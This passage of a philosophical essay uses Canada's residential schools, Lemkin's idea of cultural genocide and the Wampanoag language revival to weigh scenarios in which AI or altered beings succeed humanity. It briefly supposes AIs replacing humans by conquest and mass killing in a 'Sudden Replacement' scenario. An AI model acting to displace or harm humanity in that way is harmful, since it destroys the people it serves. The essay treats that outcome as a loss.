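From the 1880s to the 1990s, Canada sent at least 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children to residential schools, which the government funded and churches mostly ran. Staff punished many children for speaking their own languages. Thousands died, many from disease. The schools were meant to make the children part of settler society, so that their peoples would eventually stop existing as separate peoples. Richard Henry Pratt, who founded a similar school in the United States, described the aim in 1892 as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man."

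Pratt's slogan depends on the distinction between personal and collective survival. If the schools had fully succeeded, every child would have lived and had descendants, but there would have been no Cree or Lakota. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission called the policy cultural genocide in 2015, which it defined as destroying the "structures and practices that allow the group to continue as a group".

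The idea of cultural genocide goes back to Raphael Lemkin, the Polish-Jewish lawyer who coined the word "genocide" in 1944. He thought mass killing was only one way to destroy a people. An occupier could also ban their language, close their schools and replace their institutions with its own. Lemkin wanted international law to cover these methods too, and an early draft of the Genocide Convention had a section on cultural genocide.

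Delegates at the United Nations removed the ban on cultural genocide from the draft Genocide Convention in 1948, by 25 votes to 16. Denmark's delegate objected to putting the closing of libraries in the same treaty as mass murder in gas chambers. Others thought minority rights belonged in a different agreement, and some governments wanted to protect their own assimilation policies. The delegates kept one measure from that part of the draft, a ban on forcibly transferring a group's children to another group.

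The Danish objection is a good reason not to treat the two crimes as equally grave, but it doesn't show that a people survives if its members do. In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Under Article 8, indigenous peoples and individuals have a right not to suffer forced assimilation or the destruction of their culture. The declaration is not binding, and its drafters dropped the words "cultural genocide" from an earlier version. Still, it gives the right to peoples as well as to individuals, which makes sense only if a people can lose something beyond what its members lose individually.

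Most of the peoples that the schools targeted still exist, partly because parents and children resisted. Some have recovered languages that had died out. The Wampanoag of Massachusetts had had no fluent speakers for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird began reviving their language in 1993, using old letters, deeds and a Bible from 1663. Her daughter grew up speaking it. The revival needed people who still thought of themselves as Wampanoag and wanted the language back, as well as the written records.

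### Whether it is prejudice to resist

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Scott Alexander discusses the charge in *Should The Future Be Human?* and imagines a fleet of advanced aliens coming to kill us and take the Earth. He expects even Page would want humans to win. Alexander also thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out Native Americans.

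He seems clearly right. The Wampanoag could object to losing their lives and land without first proving that they were wiser than the English or would produce better art. Alexander bases his answer on the rights to life, liberty and property. He adds that aliens who want to kill us are less superior than they think, and that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it happened without force.

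This makes his case easier than Bernard Williams's case of benevolent aliens. It also leaves out what the residential schools tried to destroy. Suppose the colonists had killed no one, paid a fair price for every field and offered schools so attractive that all the children chose to become English. They would have violated none of the rights on Alexander's list, yet a Wampanoag grandmother could still grieve for her people without being prejudiced.

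### What carries over to the five cases

Sudden Replacement resembles conquest with mass killing. AIs that kept our libraries running would be like settlers who had killed a people and put its baskets in a museum. The AIs might know a great deal about us, but that knowledge would not make them a continuation of humanity.

In Slow Handover, human culture might live on without any descendants, which is the reverse of what the residential schools intended. History has no complete example of this. Reich's toolmakers come closest, but the people who joined them still had human bodies and children to raise, so the old ways of life still met many of the same needs. An AI would have no babies to soothe, so the lullabies it inherited from us would not serve their original purpose.

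The dilution arithmetic applies most directly to Merger. If each monthly update moved 1% of a person's remaining biological thinking into the machine, only about 2% would be left after 400 updates, or 33 years. The person would have agreed to each step and might never notice a large change. But while no one decides which genes to keep as they dilute, people who wanted to keep a working human part could stop the transfer at a fixed share or have engineers leave alone the functions they cared about most.

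These precedents can teach us only a limited amount about Mass Upload, because every past successor was human or nearly so. We don't doubt that the English-speaking grandchildren of Irish speakers are conscious, but we may not be able to say the same of uploads. A child of any ancestry can also learn any human language, which is why Baird could revive one. If uploads or heavily edited people lost the ability to feel homesick, they might have no way to recover that ability, even if they read about homesickness in our novels.

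The precedents for Edited Descent are mixed. *Homo erectus* shows that a lineage can change enormously over a long time and end up with people who are glad to exist, but nobody designed that change. The closest precedent for design is the residential schools, where officials decided what other people's children should be. Their plan largely failed because children remembered home, ran away or spoke their languages in secret. Parents or governments who could edit a child's brain before birth might also remove the wish to resist.
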